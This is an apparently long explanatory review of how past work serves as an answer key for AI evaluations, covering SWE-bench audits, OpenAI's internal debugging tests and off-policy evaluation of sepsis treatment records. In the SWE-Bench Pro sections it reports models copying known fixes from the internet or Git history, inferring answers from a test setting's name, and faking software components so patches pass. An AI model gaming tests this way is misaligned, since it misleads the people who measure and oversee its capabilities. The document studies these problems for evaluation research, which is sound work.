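Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and they cared more about a hypothesis's chance of being true than its novelty. A panel of people with similar training could therefore agree because they favour similar, fairly safe ideas. Such a panel might mark the best choice wrong if it is a risky one.

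In the same study, Bao and colleagues argue that any reliable model should exceed 61%, the rate at which two peer reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better across 26,731 conference submissions. They trained a small language model on the scientists' ratings, and its biology version predicted the scientists' preferences on novelty 69% of the time. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the first comes from reviews of conference papers and the second from ratings of AI-written hypotheses.

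## Past bugs as test questions: SWE-bench and OpenAI's internal evaluations

Bugs should be the best case for using past work as an answer key. A bug seems to offer a firmer standard than a panel's opinion because anyone can test a proposed fix by running the program again, and a computer can usually test a fix that differs from the original in minutes.

SWE-bench tests implementation more than research judgment. But auditors have reviewed its questions individually, which makes it useful for judging how far even a firm answer key can be trusted.

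### How one developer's fix becomes the key

SWE-bench draws on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. Somebody describes a bug in a post called an issue. A developer writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request, usually with tests to show that the bug is gone. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the main version. According to *UTBoost* (2025), the original benchmark has 2,294 pairs of issues and fixes from 12 projects written in Python.

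The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. The grader applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it, and checks that the bug is gone. The second passed both before and after, and checks that nothing else broke. The model gets no credit for the question if any test in either set fails.

The answer key is therefore the tests rather than the human patch, and a model can write very different code and still pass. But whoever wrote the tests wanted to check a particular solution. If the engineer with the crashing training jobs had fixed them by adding a function called `clear_debug_flag` and a test that calls it by name, a model that stopped the crashes by deleting the flag from a settings file would fail.

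### Correct fixes that fail

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such questions. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 questions, with three assigned to each, and OpenAI kept 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later estimated that only 5% to 10% of those 500 were flawed.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: models had learned some of the answers in training, and many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had asked at least six engineers to examine each of the 138 questions that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

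In 49 of the 82, a patch could pass only if it shared some incidental detail with the original fix. In one of these, from the Python code checker Pylint, the original developer wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the issue, but the tests import it, so if a patch solves the problem without it, the tests crash before they check anything. In another 26, the tests covered work that the issue did not describe. For example, a developer fixed three bugs in one function of SymPy, a mathematics library. The benchmark's question describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. The other seven questions had various other faults.

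Even if all 362 unaudited questions are sound, those 82 questions make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "flawed". If nobody could pass the 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so companies may have been competing over the last three points. In practice, a model can still pass some of the 82 by guessing or remembering a function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 questions that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

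OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with 731 longer tasks in its public part. In July it withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and its human engineers counted 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

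The most detailed accounting comes from a repair job. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, fixed or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks and classified each by its main defect:

| Main defect | Tasks | Likely effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or test environment | 247 | Lowers them |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 141 | Lowers them |
| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Raises them |
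| Instructions give away part of the solution | 22 | Raises them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers them |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

The top row overstates the problem because it includes many grading scripts that the team tightened across whole projects, whether or not those scripts had ever rejected a correct patch. The 141 tasks with unstated requirements are closer to what OpenAI was counting. They make up 19% of the tasks, which is in the middle of the independent auditor's range.

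These audits came late partly because bad questions were harder to notice when models were weaker. A few bad questions make little difference to the score of a model that fails most of the test, but they can account for most of the remaining failures once a model fails only one question in five.

### Poor fixes that pass

Tests can also pass incorrect solutions, and these errors get less attention because people rarely investigate a pass. One SWE-Bench Pro task required a cache, which stores recent results so the program needn't fetch them again. The tests checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed. OpenAI's human reviewers named thin test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while its AI-assisted review found this in only 4.1%, so these faults also seem easier to miss.

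VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes how the company Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of error. Datacurve drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The official tests rejected 24% of the patches judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those judged wrong.

If a model truly solves a share *t* of the tasks, those rates give it a measured score of

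0.76*t* + 0.085(1 − *t*)

A model that solves 90% of the tasks would score 69%, and one that solves 10% would score 15%. The test underrates strong models, overrates very weak ones, and shrinks an 80-point difference to 54 points. The exact numbers are uncertain because the error rates come from just 30 tasks and depend on the model judge being right. But any grader that makes both kinds of error at steady rates will reduce the differences between models' scores.

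A project may reject a patch even if it fixes the bug. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the 265. Some of the rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug.

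The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years before, and accepted 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the realistic maximum and rescales the models' results to match, so a 34% acceptance rate counts as 50%. On that scale, the automated scores were still 24 points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rates.

The comparison disadvantages the models, which had one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. For anyone who wants to use past work as an answer key, the 68% is more troubling than the 24 points, because it means current maintainers of the same projects would have sent back about a third of the human solutions. Standards may have changed since, and the reviewers lacked their usual automated checks,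 but some may have recognised an old patch and been more lenient as a result.

METR found only one issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have merged. OpenAI found 82 flawed questions, but it was measuring something different. A maintainer can refuse a patch for untidy code even if it fixes the bug, and if the tests reject it too, METR counts them as correct. OpenAI also looked only at questions that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. With 27 issues, sampling error alone allows a true rate as high as 18%.

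### Answers left in the test environment

Another weakness of using bugs with known fixes as test questions is that a model can pass by finding the fix instead of working it out.

Task instructions sometimes contain the fix. One SWE-Bench Pro task, about an error during decryption, specified which block of error-handling code to change and in which function. The repaired version of the task describes only how the program should behave.

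Sometimes the answer is in the project's own history. Programmers use Git, which stores every saved change, or commit, to a project. To pose a question, a tester rolls the files back to just before the fix, but the later commits can stay in storage unless somebody deletes them. A model can then list those commits, find the one that mentions the bug and copy the fix. This happened in SWE-bench and again in SWE-Bench Pro.

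Models most often find the fix on the open internet. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, had a model audit 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the Git history. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

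Models can also learn about the answer from subtler clues in the test setup. In one task, from a different benchmark, the model had to fix a 2019 bug in `jq`, a small data-processing tool. It couldn't reproduce the bug with the copy of `jq` already on the machine, because the testers had built the machine after the fix. It worked out that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution. OpenAI found a similar problem in a biology test that asked models which of five protein designs worked. The testers hadn't told the models that only one did, but some trial versions of GPT-6 Astra inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true".

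Jain then deleted the later history, blocked most internet access and ran the tests again:

| SWE-Bench Pro | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, highest effort | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Jain's employer, Cursor, sells AI coding tools, and its own Composer 2.5 had the largest drop in the study, so the company has little reason to invent that result.

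Opus's score fell much less than the 63% would suggest. It had passed about 637 tasks and copied the fix in about 400 of them, but its score fell by the equivalent of only 103 tasks. So it could apparently solve around three quarters of the copied tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model they don't name. It had copied the fix from GitHub on 351 tasks, and it still passed 237 of those after they blocked the site. Evidence of copying shows that a score is unreliable, but the model may still have been able to find some of the copied answers itself.

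Leakage does more harm to comparisons over time. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point in Jain's sealed environment. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, scores rose 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in the open environment but 6 in the sealed one, with both models at their highest effort. More than half of the apparent progress came from the newer model's greater tendency to look things up. OpenAI's models showed smaller gaps between the two environments, so the leak also distorted comparisons between companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro for this reason before OpenAI's audit.

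With the internet cut off, some models that couldn't download a software component built a fake one on the test machine, and their patches then passed. Dan and colleagues caught these cases by copying each patch to a fresh machine and running the tests there. They also wrote a program that fixed nothing and replaced the machine's copy of Python with a script that printed "PASSED", and the old grader gave it full marks.

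### What the repairs did to scores

Sealing the environment lowers scores while repairing the tests raises them, so before the repairs the two kinds of fault partly hid each other. Datacurve's error rates imply that a model that solved every SWE-Bench Pro task honestly would have scored only 76%, yet published scores reached 80.3%. A model could exceed 76% by copying the original fix, which contains the function names the tests expect and so passes tests that would reject an equally good solution.

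Dan and colleagues dealt with both faults by having engineers check the tasks that AI reviewers had flagged, which took 404 hours. The engineers added missing requirements to incomplete instructions and dropped tasks whose tests were wrong. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then tried to solve each repaired task from the new instructions alone, and the team kept the repair only if that solution passed. This is a better check than the one used for SWE-bench Verified, where engineers read the questions and judged whether they were fair.

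Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks, all but four, and several other systems scored above 95%. Some of the rise comes from newer models, and some may come from models memorising fixes that were public before their training, but part of it clearly comes from correcting or removing bad questions. In one task, a scanner had to report the name of an application stored in a folder called `Sample.app`. The instructions said to keep names exactly as found, while the tests expected "Sample". No model had ever passed this task, but all five systems that the team compared passed once the instructions mentioned dropping the `.app` ending.

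In the scanner task, the missing detail was trivial, and supplying it left the real work unchanged. A test of research judgment is harder to repair this way. When a reasonable research decision doesn't match the answer key, the missing detail is often the reason for preferring the recorded decision, such as a budget limit or a colleague's doubts about a dataset, so adding it may give away the answer. Dan and colleagues discarded coding tasks where that would have happened.

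### OpenAI-Proof Q&A

OpenAI built a private test on the same principle, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, from 20 problems that arose in its own research. They include unexplained drops in performance, strange readings during training and subtle bugs. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day. The test is called "OpenAI-Proof" because each one took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the files that the original runs produced, and has to diagnose the cause.

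Of the three models compared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex did best, with 5.8%. GPT-5.5, the model OpenAI was releasing, did no better. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so the best model solved 1.16 of the 20 problems, presumably an average over repeated runs. Solving one problem in 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 24%, so the order of the three models means very little.

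Three months later, OpenAI dropped the test. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that some of the problems turned out not to be solvable under test conditions, which made the results harder to interpret. A problem is solvable in this sense if a good enough investigator could reach the answer from what the test provides. The crashing training jobs show how a problem can fail to meet this standard. The engineer could change a setting on the live cluster and watch what happened. A model with only the code and the old logs could not do that, and if the debugging flag appeared in neither, the model could not find it, however skilled it was.

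OpenAI has not published how many of the 20 were unsolvable. If *k* problems were solvable, GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate on those was 1.16/*k*:

| Solvable problems | Success rate on them | Highest possible score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.8% | 100% |
| 15 | 7.7% | 75% |
| 10 | 11.6% | 50% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 25% |

The simplest interpretation of the old scores, that these models were poor at diagnosing OpenAI's hardest problems, still holds unless nearly all of the problems were impossible. It is much less clear how far the models were from the best achievable score, because with ten solvable problems, even a flawless investigator would have scored only 50%.

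The error also matters for safety, because OpenAI uses these evaluations to decide whether a model has reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which it equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. In April, it cited the results of four evaluations, including this one, as grounds for concluding that GPT-5.5 had not reached the threshold. Every impossible problem made the model look less capable and so made that conclusion look safer, although the decision also rested on the other three evaluations.

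OpenAI's choice of problems may have contributed. A bug can take a team more than a day because it needs unusual skill, or because the evidence doesn't exist until somebody runs a new experiment. Selecting the slowest cases picks up both kinds. Dan and colleagues' blind check, which gives the files to an expert who doesn't know the answer, would separate them. One success proves that a problem is solvable, but a failure doesn't prove that it isn't.

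### The Internal Research Debugging Evaluation

OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, a second test of the same general kind, uses 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.4. In July, OpenAI reported a meaningful improvement for GPT-5.6. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, or 32 of the 41 bugs. That was still below OpenAI's indicative level for "High" capability.

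OpenAI also scores more forgivingly in at least part of the analysis. When it breaks the results down by how long each bug would have taken a researcher, it gives credit for any help that would have unblocked them, including a partial explanation of the cause. This suits the way people use these models. An engineer who hears that the crashes probably come from an environment setting can find the flag in an hour or two, even if the model never names it.

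But somebody has to judge whether the help would have been enough. As in Anthropic's replay, a judge who knows the answer may give too much credit to a long list of suggestions that happens to include the right one.

OpenAI doesn't say whether the headline scores follow the same rule. The 50.5% isn't a whole number of bugs out of 41, so it may include partial credit, while the 78.05% looks like a simple count of passes. The 28-point rise between the two models might therefore mix two ways of scoring. But OpenAI also reports gains on most of its other research tests over the same period, so there is little reason to doubt that Astra is better at this.

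A high score is also evidence that most of the problems can be solved. Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs, so those 32 must have been solvable, unless the answers leaked or the grader was too lenient. The remaining nine could be hard or impossible, and if they are impossible, Astra already has the highest achievable score. On OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the models solved only one or two problems, and nobody could tell from the scores why they failed the rest.

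Most of the test starts after somebody has noticed a problem, and noticing it is often the difficult part of research. OpenAI also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misbehaviour in an AI system, or a faulty training setup, without any hint of what to look for. These are closer to testing research judgment than tasks that ask for the cause of a known failure, but with only six of them, each result would move the score by about 17 percentage points.

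## Sepsis treatment records and the choices doctors did not make

Nobody can go back and give a patient a different dose, the way a tester can run a model's bug fix to check it, so the records don't show how other doses would have worked. Medical researchers have spent years working out when old records can still show how a different set of choices would have turned out. One of the best-documented attempts concerns sepsis, a severe infection that makes organs fail.

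Sepsis can cause low blood pressure, which doctors treat with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when to start, so hospital records contain many different treatments for similar patients.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn better doses from those records. Their system, the AI Clinician, used 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering program then grouped similar blocks into 750 patient states.

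The researchers also divided the doses of each of the two treatments into five levels, one for no treatment and four for increasing amounts, which gave 25 possible combinations. For every state and combination, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states in the next block. They added 100 points at the end of the record if the patient survived and subtracted 100 if the patient died.

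The AI Clinician used these counts and points to choose a combination for each state through reinforcement learning, a method for finding the actions that earn the most reward over time. It could choose only combinations that doctors had used reasonably often in that state. The resulting set of choices, one for each state, is called a policy.

Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician's policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. They estimated the policy's value at 84.5 points, against 56.9 for the doctors. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the AI Clinician's, and that it rose as the difference between the doses grew.

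If we ignore the model's small discount on later outcomes, 56.9 points would mean that about 22% of patients died, and 84.5 points about 8%. An improvement that large should raise suspicion. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

### Why patients with matching doses can mislead

An invented hospital shows why mortality among matching patients is weak evidence. It has 100 mild and 100 severe cases, and one drug that helps both groups:

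| | Patients given the drug | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 of 100 | 95% | 90% |
| Severe | 80 of 100 | 60% | 40% |

If doctors treated everyone, 77.5% of the patients would survive, compared with 65% if they treated nobody. But among the 100 patients who got the drug, 19 mild and 48 severe cases survived, or 67%. Among the 100 who did not, 72 mild and 8 severe cases survived, or 80%. Treating nobody looks 13 points better than treating everyone because most of the untreated patients had mild cases.

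Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same problem in real sepsis records. Their study came out shortly before the AI Clinician paper and used a similar setup, and three of the AI Clinician's creators were co-authors. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. The plot was U-shaped, with mortality lowest where the gap was zero, which made the policy look right.

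Then they made the same plot for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Both produced the same U shape, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable. The sickest patients get very large doses and die more often. Nearly all the recommended doses were much smaller, so a large gap between the recommended and actual doses mostly meant that the patient was very sick.

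### Weighting the records that agree

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made under one policy, or way of deciding, to estimate how well a new policy would have done. Like the naive comparison, the basic method keeps only the records in which the new policy would have chosen the recorded action, but it gives some of those records more weight than others.

Let *b(a|x)* be the probability that the original decider took action *a* when the available information was *x*, and let *π(x)* be the action that the new policy would take. With *n* records, the estimate is

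estimated value = (1/*n*) Σ *yᵢ* / *b(aᵢ|xᵢ)*, summed over the records where *aᵢ* = *π(xᵢ)*

where *yᵢ* is the outcome in record *i*.

To see why this works, take all the patients with the same *x*, and suppose that the new policy would give them treatment *c*. The original doctors gave *c* to a share *b(c|x)* of them, so that share of the group's records remains. Each of these counts 1/*b(c|x)* times. The two factors cancel, and the group contributes, on average,

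*b(c|x)* · E[*Y(c)* | *x*] / *b(c|x)* = E[*Y(c)* | *x*]

This is the average outcome the whole group would have had on treatment *c*.

In the invented hospital, a mild patient had a 20% chance of getting the drug, so each treated mild patient counts five times. A severe patient had an 80% chance, so each treated severe patient counts 1.25 times. The 19 mild and 48 severe patients who survived after treatment then count as 95 and 60, or 155 out of 200. This gives 77.5%, the correct survival rate if everyone were treated. The same calculation for treating nobody gives the correct 65%.

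### Three conditions

The formula needs a value for *b*. A hospital can estimate it from how often doctors treated similar patients, if the records contain enough such patients.

Doctors must also have tried every option that the new policy might choose. Suppose they give the drug to all the severe patients, so the records include no untreated severe patients. A common version of the formula divides by the total of the weights instead of by *n*, which makes the estimates less erratic. In this case it would estimate that 90% of patients would survive if nobody were treated. That is the survival rate for mild patients alone, but a reader could not tell this from the estimate.

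Finally, the doctors' choices must not depend on anything that is missing from *x* and also affects the outcome. If the invented hospital had not recorded how ill its patients were, all patients would look alike, each with a 50% chance of getting the drug. Every record would then count twice, and the estimates would return to the misleading 67% and 80%.

Doctors sometimes stop vasopressors because they consider further treatment futile. In the data, this looks like a decision to stop a drug followed by a death, even though the doctor was no longer trying to prolong the patient's life. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within 24 hours of that point.

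Other hidden reasons are harder to filter out. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* gives a clinician's overall impression of the patient as an example, and calls the assumption that no such factors exist "rarely true". Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistical test can confirm that the records contain everything that mattered. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether they do.

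The AI Clinician also had information that the doctors lacked. The database dated each laboratory result to when the sample was taken, so the system used some values that had not yet reached the doctor choosing a dose. A replay of a research session would make the same mistake if it showed the model a test result that was still being computed when the researcher made the decision.

### Five choices in a row

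The formula above covers one decision, but a patient in intensive care goes through many before the outcome is known. A record then counts only if the new policy agrees with every action in it, and its weight is the product of the weights for the individual steps:

*w* = 1/*b(a₁|x₁)* × 1/*b(a₂|x₂)* × … × 1/*b(a_T|x_T)*

Suppose each record contains five choices between two options, and the doctor made each choice by flipping a fair coin. The chance that all five match a given sequence of choices is (1/2)⁵, or one in 32. About three of every hundred records would match, and each would be given a weight of 32. If all three patients survive, the estimated survival rate is close to 100%. If one of them dies, it falls by about a third.

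The sepsis records are longer, with an average of 13 four-hour blocks. If a policy agreed with the doctors 70% of the time, and each agreement were independent, only about 1% of 13-block records would match the policy in every block. Gottesman and colleagues found even fewer matches in their test data, where doctors had treated an average of 25 of the 3,855 patients exactly as the learned policy recommended. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched the full treatment of only 167 patients.

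The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks, because a short record has fewer chances to disagree. An estimate based on them is weak evidence about patients who stay for days and need repeated dose changes. When Gottesman and colleagues applied versions of the formula that divide by *n*, the results were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

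Komorowski and colleagues tried to keep more of the data by "softening" the AI policy. For the evaluation, they assumed that it took its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions 1% of the time, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. But if the 1% is spread evenly, each of the other actions has a probability of about 0.04%. Other things being equal, a record with a single disagreement between doctor and policy then gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a record with none, so most records with disagreements hardly affect the calculation.

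Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, conclude that old records are most reliable for refining what doctors already do, and less so for discovering new treatments. The same limit would apply to research, because the more original a model's choices are, the fewer records there will be to test them against.

### Articles chosen at random

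Off-policy evaluation works well when someone has made sure its conditions hold. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), Li, Chu and colleagues did this for the news box on Yahoo's front page. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed one group of visitors articles picked at random from a pool of about 20 and recorded who clicked.

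To test a new recommendation program, Li and colleagues go through this log one visit at a time. The program receives what was known about the visitor and picks an article. If Yahoo showed that same article, they keep the visit and record whether the visitor clicked. Otherwise they discard the visit, and the program learns nothing from it. They call this method replay. Unlike the replay evaluations of AI research sessions, it never grades a choice that nobody tried.

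The article was chosen at random, so no hidden fact about the visitor can have influenced which one appeared. Each of the *K* articles had a 1/*K* probability of being shown, so every kept visit has the same weight. Li and colleagues prove that the kept visits have the same distribution as visits the program would have received live, which makes the method unbiased. Each visit also involves a single decision with an immediate result, so the number of matching records doesn't shrink as it does for sepsis.

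The method still throws away most of the data. With 20 articles, it keeps about one visit in 20. That leaves roughly two million of the 40 million visits in the log, which is enough for a website.

Li and colleagues also compared the estimates with actual click rates from other visitors, to whom Yahoo was showing the articles it expected to be most popular. The two were very close on every day. In a later comparison of several learning programs, unrecorded business rules sometimes forced a particular article onto the page. This made the estimates differ from the live results by an amount that varied from day to day, but it affected the programs about equally, so comparisons between them were still valid.

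### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed to a chart of 500 versions of the model in the original paper. In most versions, a policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors.

Jeter and colleagues blamed the scoring. When a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors. It hardly counts against the AI policy if the policy would have treated the patient differently, so a policy can limit the effect of hard cases on its score by recommending different treatment from what the doctors gave.

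They also built their own version of the system. For the one patient whose treatment they plotted, it recommended nothing for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this rerun was not a reproduction. Jeter and colleagues had used different code, one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. The objection is fair, and one patient's chart proves little, but the complaint about scoring doesn't depend on the rerun.

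The two sides largely agree on why the no-treatment policy scored as it did. Komorowski and colleagues explain that its score comes only from patients who received no treatment, who were the healthiest. They argue that the AI policy can't benefit in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This does show that the AI policy's score doesn't come mainly from untreated patients, but the patients who matched the policy may still have been atypical in other respects, as they were in Gottesman and colleagues' similar setup.

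The reply also accepts that where the doctors and the policy differ, little can be inferred about either, regardless of which was right. This damages the headline claim most, because a policy can only be better than the doctors where it chooses differently.

Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended combination more than 5% of the time, so most of the advice was not very unusual. In the other 237, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less, so each step where the treatment given matched the recommendation multiplies a record's weight by at least 20. The researchers also simulated patients under the doctors' own policy and got a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. This is a good check that the model describes what happened under the treatments doctors gave, but it can't test the model's predictions for treatments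 they didn't give.

The reply also discusses the chart of mortality against dose. Because the chart averages the gap over a patient's whole record, a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

Two of Gottesman and colleagues' experiments raise a more basic doubt about what such systems learn. In one, their policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated almost all of those patients aggressively and many had died, so the program favoured minimal treatment, which had hardly ever been tried on them. In the other, they re-sorted the patients into 100 states from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. These policies can't all be optimal, and the records were too thin to show which was best.

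Komorowski and colleagues have always presented the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed testing on current patients. A registry entry for *AI Clinician XP2* describes an observational study of the system running in real time in intensive care, with 64 planned participants and a February 2023 start date. The entry was last updated that month and lists the study's status as unknown.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how doctors respond to such advice by putting 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin and a screen of dose recommendations. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made some of them dangerous. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones.

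This is reassuring about supervision, because most of the dangerous doses would not have reached a patient. But it doesn't test whether the AI Clinician's policy saves lives. A doctor's rejection also doesn't prove that a recommendation was wrong, since doctors rejected nearly three in ten of the safe ones. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a 2026 review, reports that most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation, with limited use on current patients.

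### Selective labels

Sometimes a past decision determines whether an outcome can be observed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in their 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as the example. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether the defendant returns for trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned, so a program that would have released that defendant can't be marked right or wrong.

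In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while consulting for a small-loans company. When loan officers approved an application that the AI system would have refused, the company could tell from the repayment record who was right, but it had no such record when they refused one that the system would have approved. The officers might also have had reasons they never wrote down, so the company couldn't assume that refused applicants would have behaved like similar applicants who got loans.

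The commentary explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives a range instead of a single number. Suppose an AI system would approve 600 loan applicants. Loan officers approved 500 of them, 50 of whom defaulted, and refused the other 100. The system's default rate would be 8% (50 of 600) if all 100 refused applicants would have repaid and 25% (150 of 600) if none would have, and the records alone can't narrow that range.

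An evaluator could get a narrower range by trusting the experts where they are consistent. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes using that consistency to fill some of the gaps in the data. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the evaluator treats those applicants as likely defaulters. This is sensible when the experts have good reasons, but, like a panel key, it can reproduce their shared mistakes.

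### Applying the conditions to research logs

Research logs have the same gaps, and the tools that help with medical records work less well on them. The engineer whose training jobs were crashing tested environment settings one at a time, but the log doesn't give the probability that the engineer would choose this step. Somebody could estimate it by watching many engineers handle similar crashes, or by using a model trained to predict researchers' next steps, such as the one Gong and colleagues built. But few incidents are as alike as two patients with sepsis, and the estimate wouldn't account for any private reason, such as a colleague's remark about a recent change to the settings.

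An engineer's options are also open-ended. The AI Clinician chose from 25 combinations, while an engineer can write any command or design a new experiment. If a model proposes something that no engineer has tried in that situation, *b* is zero and there is no record to weight. As Gottesman and colleagues wrote in 2018, "At its core, we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried."

The range method still works but gives little information. Suppose that at 20 of the 129 detours in Anthropic's replay, a model suggested a step that somebody later took, and all 20 worked. The share of the model's suggestions that would have worked could then be anywhere from 16% to 100%. To narrow this range, an evaluator would have to simulate the missing results or carry out the untried steps.

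Researchers could improve future logs by recording the options they considered and why they rejected them, which would leave fewer reasons hidden. When two experiments looked equally promising, they could flip a coin and record that they had done so. This would make *b* exactly one half, as in Li and colleagues' log, and a model's choice between the two would match the recorded one about half the time.

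In 40 such coin flips, a model's choice would match the coin's about 20 times. A success rate based on 20 decisions has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so a laboratory would need to pool records from many projects. Each experiment would also need a result that someone could score soon afterwards. Researchers would agree to flip a coin only when they had no strong preference, so the pooled score would cover close calls and leave out decisions where an experienced researcher was confident and a model disagreed.

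## Diagnostic cases with simulated test results

Statistical reweighting can only score choices that somebody made at least occasionally. For untried choices, a benchmark can instead invent the outcome. Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) does this. In it, a doctor or an AI system works through a published medical case by asking questions and ordering tests. When the solver orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ordered, a language model makes up a plausible result.

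### From a case report to an interactive patient

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark from 304 consecutive New England Journal of Medicine cases published between 2017 and 2025. The cases come from clinicopathological conferences, the same kind of teaching session in which the 1988 study of hindsight in doctors took place.

The solver starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case opens with a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms had not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The solver can then ask about the patient's history or physical examination, order specific tests, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

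A language model called the gatekeeper responds to each of the solver's requests. It has the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It gives findings without interpreting them and refuses vague requests, so the solver has to order a complete blood count rather than "blood work". At the end, a second model, the judge, compares the solver's diagnosis with the published one.

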